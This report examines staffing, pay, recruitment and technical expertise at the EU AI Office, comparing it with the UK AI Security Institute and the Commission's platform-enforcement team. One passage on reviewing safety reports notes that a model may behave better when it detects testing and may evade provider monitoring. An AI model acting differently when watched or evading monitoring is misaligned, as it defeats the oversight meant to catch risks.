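# The debate over staffing, technical expertise and resources at the EU AI Office

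## What the AI Office has to supervise and which staff do it

The EU AI Office supervises the most capable AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2024, critics have argued that the office has too few people, too little money and too little technical knowledge of AI safety to do this job. The Commission replies that the office is growing and that most of its safety staff have technical backgrounds.

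The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, rather than a separate agency. In law, every reference to the office is a reference to the Commission, so its staff are on Commission contracts and its decisions are Commission decisions. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on the general-purpose models underneath, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service. National regulators therefore cannot take over this work if the Commission is short of staff.

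### What the Act asks of model providers

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks. A company that places such a model on the EU market (its "provider") must keep technical documentation on it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training material, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis notes in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

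The Act imposes more requirements where a model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the European Commission's list of these risks, which includes cyber offence, loss of control over a model, manipulation that harms people, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Commission assesses using a threshold of computing power, or if the Commission designates it.

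*Article 55*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails (adversarial testing). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The evaluations have to reflect "the state of the art". This requirement adds to the supervisor's work because methods for testing AI models change within months, and an official who learned them two years ago can no longer tell whether a provider meets the standard.

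Most large providers show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A provider outside the code has to demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission then has to assess a scheme it did not help write, which takes more staff time than assessing a signatory.

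The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. In between, the office could talk to providers but not compel them to do anything.

### From a request for documents to a fine

Enforcement normally starts with a request for documents or other information. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. Before sending a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

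Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model if the documents don't give it enough information to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives. The office can demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses it) or to the source code, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model.

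*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted two weeks before the powers began, sets out how far this access can go. It may include the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and may have whatever access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see how officials test its model. Only engineers who already understand how large models work internally could make much use of this access.

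*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request mitigation only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, so an office that could neither run nor commission a good evaluation would lose this power too. A provider can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way companies settle EU competition cases. In urgent cases, the July 2026 rules allow interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, before formal proceedings open. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

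Secondary sources disagree about the fines, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling applies to any intentional or negligent breach of the relevant rules. It also applies to ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation.

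Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says the office can levy fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that is the maximum for banned AI practices (7% or €35 million, whichever is higher). Christoph correctly gives the office's maximum as 3%, and puts this at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. However, Christoph adds a lower cap, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer requests or deny access. Article 101 contains no such cap. The table of penalties in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that it comes from Article 99, where it applies to misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. If Christoph were right, a company could cut its maximum fine by two thirds by refusing to cooperate, but Article 101 allows no such reduction.

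### What one case would take

When a provider releases a new model with systemic risk, someone at the AI Office has to decide whether to believe the provider's safety report. The provider might conclude, for example, that the model gives hackers little extra help and stays under human control.

On hacking, the report will probably list exercises that the model failed to solve. A low score may only reflect a weak test, so a good reviewer will check whether the testers gave the model the tools, time and repeated attempts that a real attacker would have, and whether they tested a version without its trained refusals. Loss of control is even harder to assess, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, and the provider's monitoring may miss a model that tries to evade it. These assessments require technical knowledge that a lawyer cannot get from reading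 the Act.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants to the two units that apply the Act, lists ten kinds of technology specialist. They include security specialists who can assess a model's offensive capability; safety specialists with experience in evaluations, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model); and people who combine broad knowledge of AI with knowledge of one risk area, such as loss of control or cyber. Others would look after computing infrastructure or forecast where the technology is going.

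If staff doubt the report, the office may want to run its own test. Its decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and may set minimum levels of speed and throughput, so someone at the office has to know what the test requires. For example, a test in which the model works as an agent for hours, over hundreds of runs, would take too long on a slow connection. Staff then have to build the test, run it securely and interpret the results.

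Outside experts can do part of this. Before appointing one, the Commission has to examine the expert's information security and independence, including any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators who could assess frontier models even thinner than the office's own staff. The office also still needs officials who can write a contractor's assignment and notice when the findings are wrong.

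If the test goes badly for the provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes, before it can fine the company. It must give access to its file, including to outside lawyers and technical experts the provider has hired, and resolve claims of business secrecy document by document. It must also establish that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the evaluation has to convince judges after the company's specialists have searched it for mistakes.

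This is why the same job call also seeks lawyers who have worked on compliance checks or investigations in EU digital, competition or product safety law, paralegals to keep case files and deadlines in order, and operations staff to track dealings with each provider. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, though each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The call offers one-year contracts at first, with extensions up to six years in total, so staff could well leave before a case ends.

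### Six units, two advisers and an outside panel

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, and two of them apply the AI Act. The Regulation and Compliance unit, A2 in the Commission's organisation chart, coordinates the application of the law across the EU, contributes to investigations and administers sanctions. The AI Safety unit, A3, identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works on evaluation, testing and possible mitigations.

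The other four mostly do different work. EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published when the Commission presented the office, describes one unit that funds research in AI and robotics, another that promotes the uptake of AI and tracks investment, and a third that works with international partners on projects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. A unit for AI in health and life science has since joined them.

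One of the AI Office's two advisers handles international affairs. The other, the lead scientific adviser, is supposed to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now holds that post after a long vacancy.

The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and one member is the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how far people can still monitor what models do, and on AI that improves itself.

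The panel's main instrument is the "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been placed there. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the voting rule, which requires at least a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and the Commission may appoint panel members as independent experts for an evaluation. The panel is therefore a real source of expertise, but its members have other jobs and cannot open a case or sign a decision.

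### Three ways of counting the staff

People who argue about the size of the AI Office often cite numbers that count different groups of staff. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, a Commission official gave Soares all the figures needed to distinguish these groups.

| Group | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | 145 | Everything, including research funding and the promotion of AI |
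| Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3) together | 72 | Applying the AI Act, to AI systems as well as to models |
| AI Safety (A3) alone | 38 | Assessing the most capable models |

Sources give slightly different staff numbers, but the differences are too small to matter. Politis reports 71 people for the two units together. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 people and the AI Safety unit more than 40. Virkkunen added that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's web page still gives "more than 125" for the whole office.

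Using one group's headcount to answer a question about another causes bigger misunderstandings. The total for the whole office is the least informative about supervision. A commentary in the European Business Review complained early on that it included work on international coordination and AI for societal good as well as the AI Act. The total is also of little use for measuring growth. EUbusiness reported more than 140 staff in May 2024, almost the same as in July 2026, but an unchanged total could hide a shift of posts towards enforcement or away from it. The first plan for some 100 staff, reported by Euronews (2024), also covered the whole office.

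The 72 people in A2 and A3 are a fairer measure of the office's capacity to bring cases, although some of them work on rules for AI systems unrelated to frontier models. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", roughly half the two units' combined staff. The office's ability to judge a provider's tests for cyber misuse depends mainly on the 38 people in AI Safety.

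The Commission has also proposed another 38 employees for the AI Office, in addition to the 38 above, subject to the 2027 EU budget. McNeil's report for the Associated Press described these additional 38 as a new team about to start monitoring AI companies, although the posts had not yet been funded.

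## The first hiring plan, pay and vacant posts

In early 2024, the Commission told diplomats from the member states that the AI Office would need about 100 staff, according to minutes cited in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). Its first staffing plan was to recruit 80 people from outside the Commission and transfer 20 from within.

The EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027 made no provision for the office, so the Commission proposed to shift funds within the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Member states were the first to raise doubts about resources. Before Parliament voted on the AI Act, several governments, including those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how the shift would work and wanted assurance that the office would have enough staff.

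How the Commission financed the office also limited the kinds of jobs it could offer. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) required DG CONNECT to find the office's permanent officials among its existing staff, unless the yearly allocation gave it more posts. Digital Europe's administrative budget would pay for the other staff. In practice, most newcomers have had to accept temporary contracts on fixed pay scales.

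### From 100 staff to 140

On 29 May 2024 the Commission presented the office's structure and raised the total to more than 140. Some 80 of these still had to be recruited, as Kroet (2024) reported the same day in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. The other 60 or so already worked for the Commission, most of them presumably in the DG CONNECT directorate that became the AI Office, which Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identifies as the former Department A. Some readers nevertheless took the total to mean that 140 people were about to start work. The Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), for example, gave that as the number of staff on the opening date of 16 June.

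Both plans provided for about 80 recruits. The higher total included 40 more people because it counted about 60 existing staff instead of 20.

| Date | Staff in place | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | – | about 100 | Kroet |
| May 2024 | about 60 | 140 | Kroet |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | about 160 by the end of 2025 | Transformer |
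| July 2026 | 145 | – | Soares |

Between May 2024 and July 2026 the office grew by about 85 people, to 145. The Commission therefore delivered the promised increase, though it took up to two years, but missed the later target of about 160. The figure of 140 from May 2024 is not comparable with the 145, because only the later number is a headcount.

### The complaint of spring 2024

In March 2024 the Commission said it would start looking for a head of the AI Office only once the AI Act had full approval. A spokesperson told Kroet (2024, *Commission to look for head of AI Office*) that until then, two policy units of DG CONNECT would do the office's work under their existing managers.

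This did not satisfy three MEPs from different political groups, Kim van Sparrentak, Svenja Hahn and Axel Voss, who put a priority question to the Commission on 11 April. In *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (2024), they wanted the director to be an international expert with a deep understanding of both AI technology and its governance, who could also withstand heavy lobbying. They raised resources only indirectly, by arguing that the office would need good management "to attract and especially keep top talent". They also asked whether candidates would appear at public hearings before Parliament.

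By mid-May the criticism had widened. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* described the office as "understaffed and leaderless" and reported concern about its limited budget, slow hiring and the workload of its existing staff. The Commission had identified 64 deliverables for the office, and the Act's first bans were due to apply within months. Officials insisted preparations were on track.

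On 23 May, Kroet (2024) reported in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* that the choice of a head might have to wait until after the summer. The Commission appointed Lucilla Sioli six days later. Sioli had been an EU official since 1997 and already ran the directorate that became the office. Her appointment avoided a long search and put someone in charge who knew the staff and the file, but the three MEPs had wanted an international search for a technical expert.

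It also settled only the part of the complaint about leadership. In June, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) listed heads for four of the five units the office then had. The two vacant posts, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were the senior ones that most needed knowledge of how advanced models work.

### Pay for technology specialists

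The Commission opened its first two calls for applicants on 7 March 2024, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). The specialists would be contract agents, employed for one year at first. They needed a master's degree in a relevant subject and one year of technical experience, which were low formal requirements for people who would supervise the most advanced AI companies. Experience of evaluating models was an advantage but not required.

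The pay examples in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring*, a guide to the call from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, are for someone who moves to Brussels and lives with a partner:

| Situation | Approximate net monthly pay |
|---|---|
| Two years' experience, no children | €4,180 |
| More than five years' experience, no children | €4,670 |
| More than five years' experience, two children under six | €6,170 |

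Two small children therefore add about €1,500 a month, three times as much as the additional experience does. EU institutions normally pay family allowances on top of a fixed salary scale, but this system leaves managers with little to offer a gifted engineer without children who also has an offer from Google.

These amounts are after tax. Contract agents pay an EU tax on their salaries but no national income tax, and those who move from abroad may receive an expatriation allowance, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Comparing gross salaries therefore makes the Commission's pay look less competitive than it is, particularly in Belgium, where income tax is high.

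Even so, the pay gap with industry is too large for tax treatment to close. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the office's recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few could earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who could earn $1 million in industry would give up at least 88% of it, before tax, by joining the office.

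Other public employers also offered more. According to a spring 2024 Reuters report carried by Fox News, EU bodies including the AI Office offered around $65,166 a year, while the US Department of Homeland Security advertised $143,000 for AI specialists. Italy's data protection authority tried to hire four AI experts after temporarily blocking ChatGPT, but a dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues, according to the same report.

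Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who played a key role in the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector, but that "they don't compete" with what AI experts command. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed pay scales that leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025) for a team leader in the Regulation and Compliance unit supports Baneth's claim. Candidates needed at least five years' legal experience, including four leading or coordinating a team. Yet an outsider would normally start at the grade of a matching recruitment competition or, if there was none, at AD5, the usual entry grade for graduates. The Commission could raise that to AD6 or AD7, depending partly on the labour market, and to AD8 only "under very exceptional circumstances".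 The same grading rules apply to engineers hired as temporary agents.

Sioli said in May 2024 that the office had received more than 500 applications, many of them from young people. The pay seems to have been good enough for early-career specialists but too low for most people with years of experience inside an AI company, who would know best where a provider's safety tests might mislead. Even so, the European Commission (2026) again wants contract agents for the extra enforcement posts it plans for 2027.

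### Nationality and the length of the procedure

Applicants also had to be EU citizens, and more money for posts would not by itself increase the number of AI experts who met that requirement. Siddhi Pal, who researches AI talent at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Pal said many of the best move to the United States for higher pay or settle in London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona rather than Brussels.

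Despite the citizenship rule, the Commission may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. It pointed this out in 2023, when it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as its chief competition economist. Scott Morton withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Kroet recalled the case in May 2025, when the Commission said it would prefer a European as lead scientific adviser. An exception for an American AI researcher would probably have met the same objections, since the adviser would help to judge mostly American companies.

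Transformer also reported that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any fixed requirement existed and suspected "an implicit political desire" for a range of perspectives. In its 2025 vacancy notice, the Commission "strongly" encouraged applicants from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but it reserved no posts and promised to recruit on merit. Because the list covers more than half the member states, it can hardly have excluded many good candidates. Informal pressure could still have affected individual choices, but Transformer gave no example of a candidate who lost out. The citizenship rule and the pay are much better documented obstacles.

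The evidence that hiring was slow is clearer. Applications for the first technology specialist posts closed on 27 March 2024, interviews were to run from late spring to autumn, and the Commission hoped that the first recruits would start from autumn. In mid-December it still described this recruitment as under way. Part of the delay comes from the recruitment rules. Contract agents have to pass an EU selection test. For temporary posts, which pay more, the Commission must first consider its own officials, officials from other EU institutions and people who have passed an EU recruitment competition. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

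The Commission tried to supplement these calls with staff on loan from national administrations. In a May 2024 letter, Kyriacos Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in its personnel department, asked the member states for 20 experts. Only six would be technology specialists, while seven would be lawyers and seven policy specialists. The loans would last one year, with a possible extension of up to four. They could bring in people quickly, but national governments were also short of AI experts, as the Italian case suggests.

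### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The Commission first said it would recruit the lead scientific adviser externally. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* that by September 2024 the Commission was instead trying to fill the post with an official from the EU institutions.

Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected that autumn in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring and operations, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They considered talent the main bottleneck because the office had to answer questions that nobody had yet settled, such as whether a given model poses a systemic risk. They thought it very unlikely that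 any official had the right credentials, since such a person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company.

Petropoulos and Reddel pointed to the American AI Safety Institute, which had hired the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano within about three months, and to similar speed in Britain. After more than 100 days, the EU office had neither an adviser nor a head of AI safety. They added that if the Commission's rules prevented the AI Office from recruiting outside scientists, the office should perhaps limit itself to regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new institution.

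They were soon proved right about the internal search. According to Bertuzzi's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (2024), the Commission opened the post to outsiders in October because it had found nobody suitable among EU officials. It accepted applications from 15 November to 13 December (European Commission, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and set the grade at AD13, far above the usual ceiling for temporary agents.

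The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) estimates basic pay for the post at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. At up to €180,000 a year, the offer just reached the bottom of the range that Petropoulos and Reddel had in mind. Candidates also needed EU citizenship and at least 15 years of professional experience. The experience requirement ruled out anyone who had started work after 2009, including many of the researchers who built their careers on the methods behind today's models.

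Dozens of people applied, but the post was still vacant in May 2025, five months after the deadline. Both it and the post of head of AI safety were vacant in autumn 2025, although the rules for general-purpose models had applied since 2 August. The office therefore spent more than a year recruiting its technical staff and preparing to supervise the most capable models without either of the people who were supposed to lead that work.

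The AI Office still recruited some good technical specialists. Transformer counted 27 technology specialists from hiring rounds in March and July 2024, equal to about a fifth of the office's staff in autumn 2025. The first member of the AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK AI Security Institute, which can pay more than the Commission and hire almost any nationality for technical posts.

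These appointments count against the strongest version of Petropoulos and Reddel's argument, since all three specialists joined an office without a scientific leader. They also show that some people will accept lower pay to help enforce the law. But three people are a small sample, and at least two members of the AI Office moved the other way, to the UK institute, in 2025. An adviser in place from the start might also have attracted more senior researchers or designed the office's evaluations earlier. The Commission eventually filled both posts, appointing Abate as scientific adviser and Matthieu Delescluse as head of AI safety. MLex reported Delescluse's appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

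## The calls for 200 staff and the comparison with the UK

In December 2024 the AI Office still had no head of AI safety and no scientific adviser, and its critics began to quantify its shortages. Axel Voss, an MEP who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, was one of three MEPs who had asked for an expert director that spring. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) wrote that the office had around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on the Act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had more than 150. Voss wrote that Britain therefore had "five times the capacity of the EU for AI oversight", even though it had no law to implement.

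Voss demanded more than 200 staff for the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) and the AI Safety unit (A3) by the end of 2025. The article also listed signs of strain. Companies had waited months for the template they would need to summarise their training material, and the Commission had opened its consultation on banned AI practices only three months before the bans applied. The office had issued its first call for lawyers and policy specialists the week before, nine months after the call for technology specialists.

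The factor of five is 150 divided by 30. It compares everyone at the British institute, including policy and operations staff, with only part of the AI Office. The ratio between the two whole organisations is about 1.8.

A comparison of technical staff gives a ratio somewhere in between. The institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records more than 30 by May. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in its 2024 hiring rounds, though some had probably not started by December. If the institute met its target, it had about twice that number. But some of the 30 people in Voss's count worked on matters such as the banned practices, so the gap in staff for advanced models alone may have been wider than five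 to one. Voss was right that Britain was well ahead, but "five times" is too precise for figures that count different things.

### Who else asked for more staff

Speaking about enforcement at a conference in Washington on 9 May 2025, Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser in Parliament, said that "most member states are almost broke" and that their regulators were losing technical staff to companies that paid far more (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, Bloomberg Law). Governments might also hesitate to enforce rules against AI companies in which they were investing.

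Most of this concerns national authorities, not the AI Office. About the Commission, Zenner said only that it faced the same competition for talent. He expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. If that applies to the AI Office too, it would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest, about a year after its enforcement powers began.

On 25 June 2025 more than 40 people and organisations sent an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote mainly to defend the Code of Practice, then in its last weeks of drafting, against industry pressure. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, signed because lobbyists were making a final push to weaken or derail the code, according to ALLAI's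 *Open Letter*. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes the letter's warning that model providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing".

The signatories made three requests, covering staffing, mandatory third-party testing and a way to update the code quickly in an emergency. They wanted 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 in the AI Office as a whole, with safety and security experts recruited from around the world, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*.

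The signatories' demand was much smaller than Voss's, although both used the number 200. The signatories asked the Commission to double an office that had about 100 staff at the time. Voss wanted 200 people in two units alone, nearly seven times the 30 he had counted working on the AI Act. Both took the number from the Commission's promise to expand the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (the EU law on online platforms) to 200, not from an estimate of the work involved.

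That autumn Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the office needed more staff to carry out its tasks and meet the legal deadlines. Uuk thought the need was more urgent because AI developers had shown interest in using the Code of Practice as a worldwide baseline, which would make its quality matter outside Europe too. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher formerly of Google DeepMind, said in the same article that officials who set a computing threshold or decide what a company must make auditable need to know in detail how developers train and deploy models.

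In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) also urged the Commission to recruit staff faster, especially technical experts. They cited the UK institute's 250 employees as an example. These calls were not fully independent of one another. Zenner works for Voss, and Torchio and Goodger thank experts from the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute also funds its publisher.

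A letter that 31 civil-society groups sent to Henna Virkkunen in September 2025 was separate from the campaign for more staff and raised problems that a larger AI Office would not have solved. According to MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025), the groups criticised delays in setting up national authorities and the Commission's talk of pausing parts of the law.

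### How the UK institute hired faster

By August 2025 the gap in total staff had hardly changed since Voss wrote, but the British institute's lead in technical staff had grown.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff, late summer and autumn 2025 | about 250 | more than 125 |
| Technical staff | about 90 | 27 technology specialists from the 2024 hiring rounds |
| Start-up money | £100 million | €46.5 million |
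| Advertised gross pay | £85,000 to £145,000 | about £41,000 to £89,000 |
| Foreign nationals | almost all nationalities for technical posts | EU citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Power to compel AI companies | none | from August 2026 |

The figures of 90 and 27 probably overstate the gap in technical staff a little, because the AI Office also had technically trained staff who joined by other routes.

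The start-up figures come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank where Petropoulos and Reddel work. At the exchange rates Transformer used, Britain's £100 million was about two and a half times the EU sum. Neither figure is an annual budget, and the EU money was for an office with a much wider range of tasks.

CFG also describes the UK's £100 million in one place as the funding secured until 2030, which would be only about £14 million a year, and in another as an initial investment on top of a commitment to maintain the AI Security Institute's 2024/25 annual funding until 2030. The second description must be right, since the institute now reports £66 million per financial year. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. CFG could not say how much the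 EU would spend on its office after the start-up phase, so the difference in long-term funding may be larger than the start-up figures suggest.

The institute kept civil-service grades but raised pay by adding an allowance. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised research engineer jobs with a base salary of £42,495 at the lower grade plus an allowance of £42,505, for a total of £85,000. At the higher grade, the total reached £135,000. A later listing on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, goes up to £145,000, more than half of which is allowance. The allowance is paid for technical skill, unlike the Commission's family and expatriation allowances.

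The lowest salary the British institute offered was close to the highest the AI Office advertised, although EU staff pay less tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. The institute still recruited about 90 technical staff while paying far less than top AI companies, so a public employer evidently does not have to match industry salaries to attract them.

Britain also exempted some of the institute's jobs from the usual hiring rules. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. British law lets the Commission exempt appointments from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, and the 2024 advertisement labels the job "not fair and open". *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes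 how the Commission first gave a single approval for a small number of such hires in particular kinds of role, then raised the limit as the institute reported on its use of the exemption.

The exemption removed the recruitment competition rules, but candidates still faced a demanding selection process. The advertisement lists a coding test, a take-home technical task and up to four interviews. The AI Office, by contrast, had to follow the ordinary EU recruitment rules.

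The AI Security Institute says it can hire people from almost any country for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil-service nationality rules, and some posts require a security clearance that usually takes at least two years of residence in Britain. The institute was less open in 2024, when its advertisement told applicants who did not meet the nationality rules that it might be able to borrow them from another employer.

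### A research institute and a regulator

The UK's AI Security Institute has no law to enforce, so Torchio and Goodger are wrong in one important respect when they describe its mandate as comparable to the AI Office's. The institute calls itself a research institution within a government department. It has tested more than 30 advanced models with the cooperation of their developers, who it says "continue to work with us", but it cannot fine a company that refuses access.

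CFG concluded in 2024 that the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". It was the only body in the international network of such institutes with regulatory powers, and the Commission had given it the role of a safety institute as an afterthought. CFG suggested that the office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But the office could not hand over all its technical work, because it has to judge for itself whether a provider's risk assessment complies with the law.

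Because the institute is not a regulator, it needs no case handlers to prepare a fine or defend it in court. A regulator with the same technical ambitions would therefore need more people. But the institute also does fundamental research, and the AI Office needs fewer staff because it can use much of that research without repeating it. For example, the institute released its testing software, Inspect, free of charge in 2024.

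Uuk argued that since Britain had built so large a team without any law to enforce, it was "hard to understand why the EU AI Office is much less ambitious". This is a fair criticism of the Commission's hiring, because the British government assembled some 90 technical specialists in about two years. But the number Britain hired doesn't establish how many the AI Office needs.

### The Digital Services Act team as a yardstick

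The Commission's own enforcement team for online platforms is a closer match for the AI Office. It belongs to the same department, hires under the same rules and supervises some of the same companies. In January 2025 Virkkunen promised to expand it from 150 to 200 staff by the end of the year, according to Table.Media's *Commission to step up fight against disinformation* (2025). Three months later a spokesperson put the team at 127, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (2025). The Commission was advertising 60 more posts at the time. The counts of 150 and 127 presumably cover different groups of staff.

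Large platforms pay for most of their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the cost and divides it among them, charging each provider no more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit, according to Euronews. It charged them €58.2 million for 2025. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no such fee, so the AI Office had to compete for money within the EU budget.

The figures below come from two of the European Commission's yearly accounts of the fee, both titled *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025 and 2026), which cover consecutive years.

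| Digital Services Act supervision | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New staff recruited for all work on the Act | 51 | 80 |
| Average full-time equivalents on fee-funded work | about 81 | about 138 |
| Planned spending on fee-funded staff | €19.4 million | €29.2 million |
| Actual spending on fee-funded staff | €12.6 million | €21.2 million |

The fee helped the team to grow, but the team underspent its staff budget by 35% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, both times because recruitment took longer than planned. A fee on AI companies would therefore have given the AI Office money for posts, but the office would not have filled them quickly. The fee might also have brought lawsuits, since eleven court cases over the platform fees were pending in March 2026.

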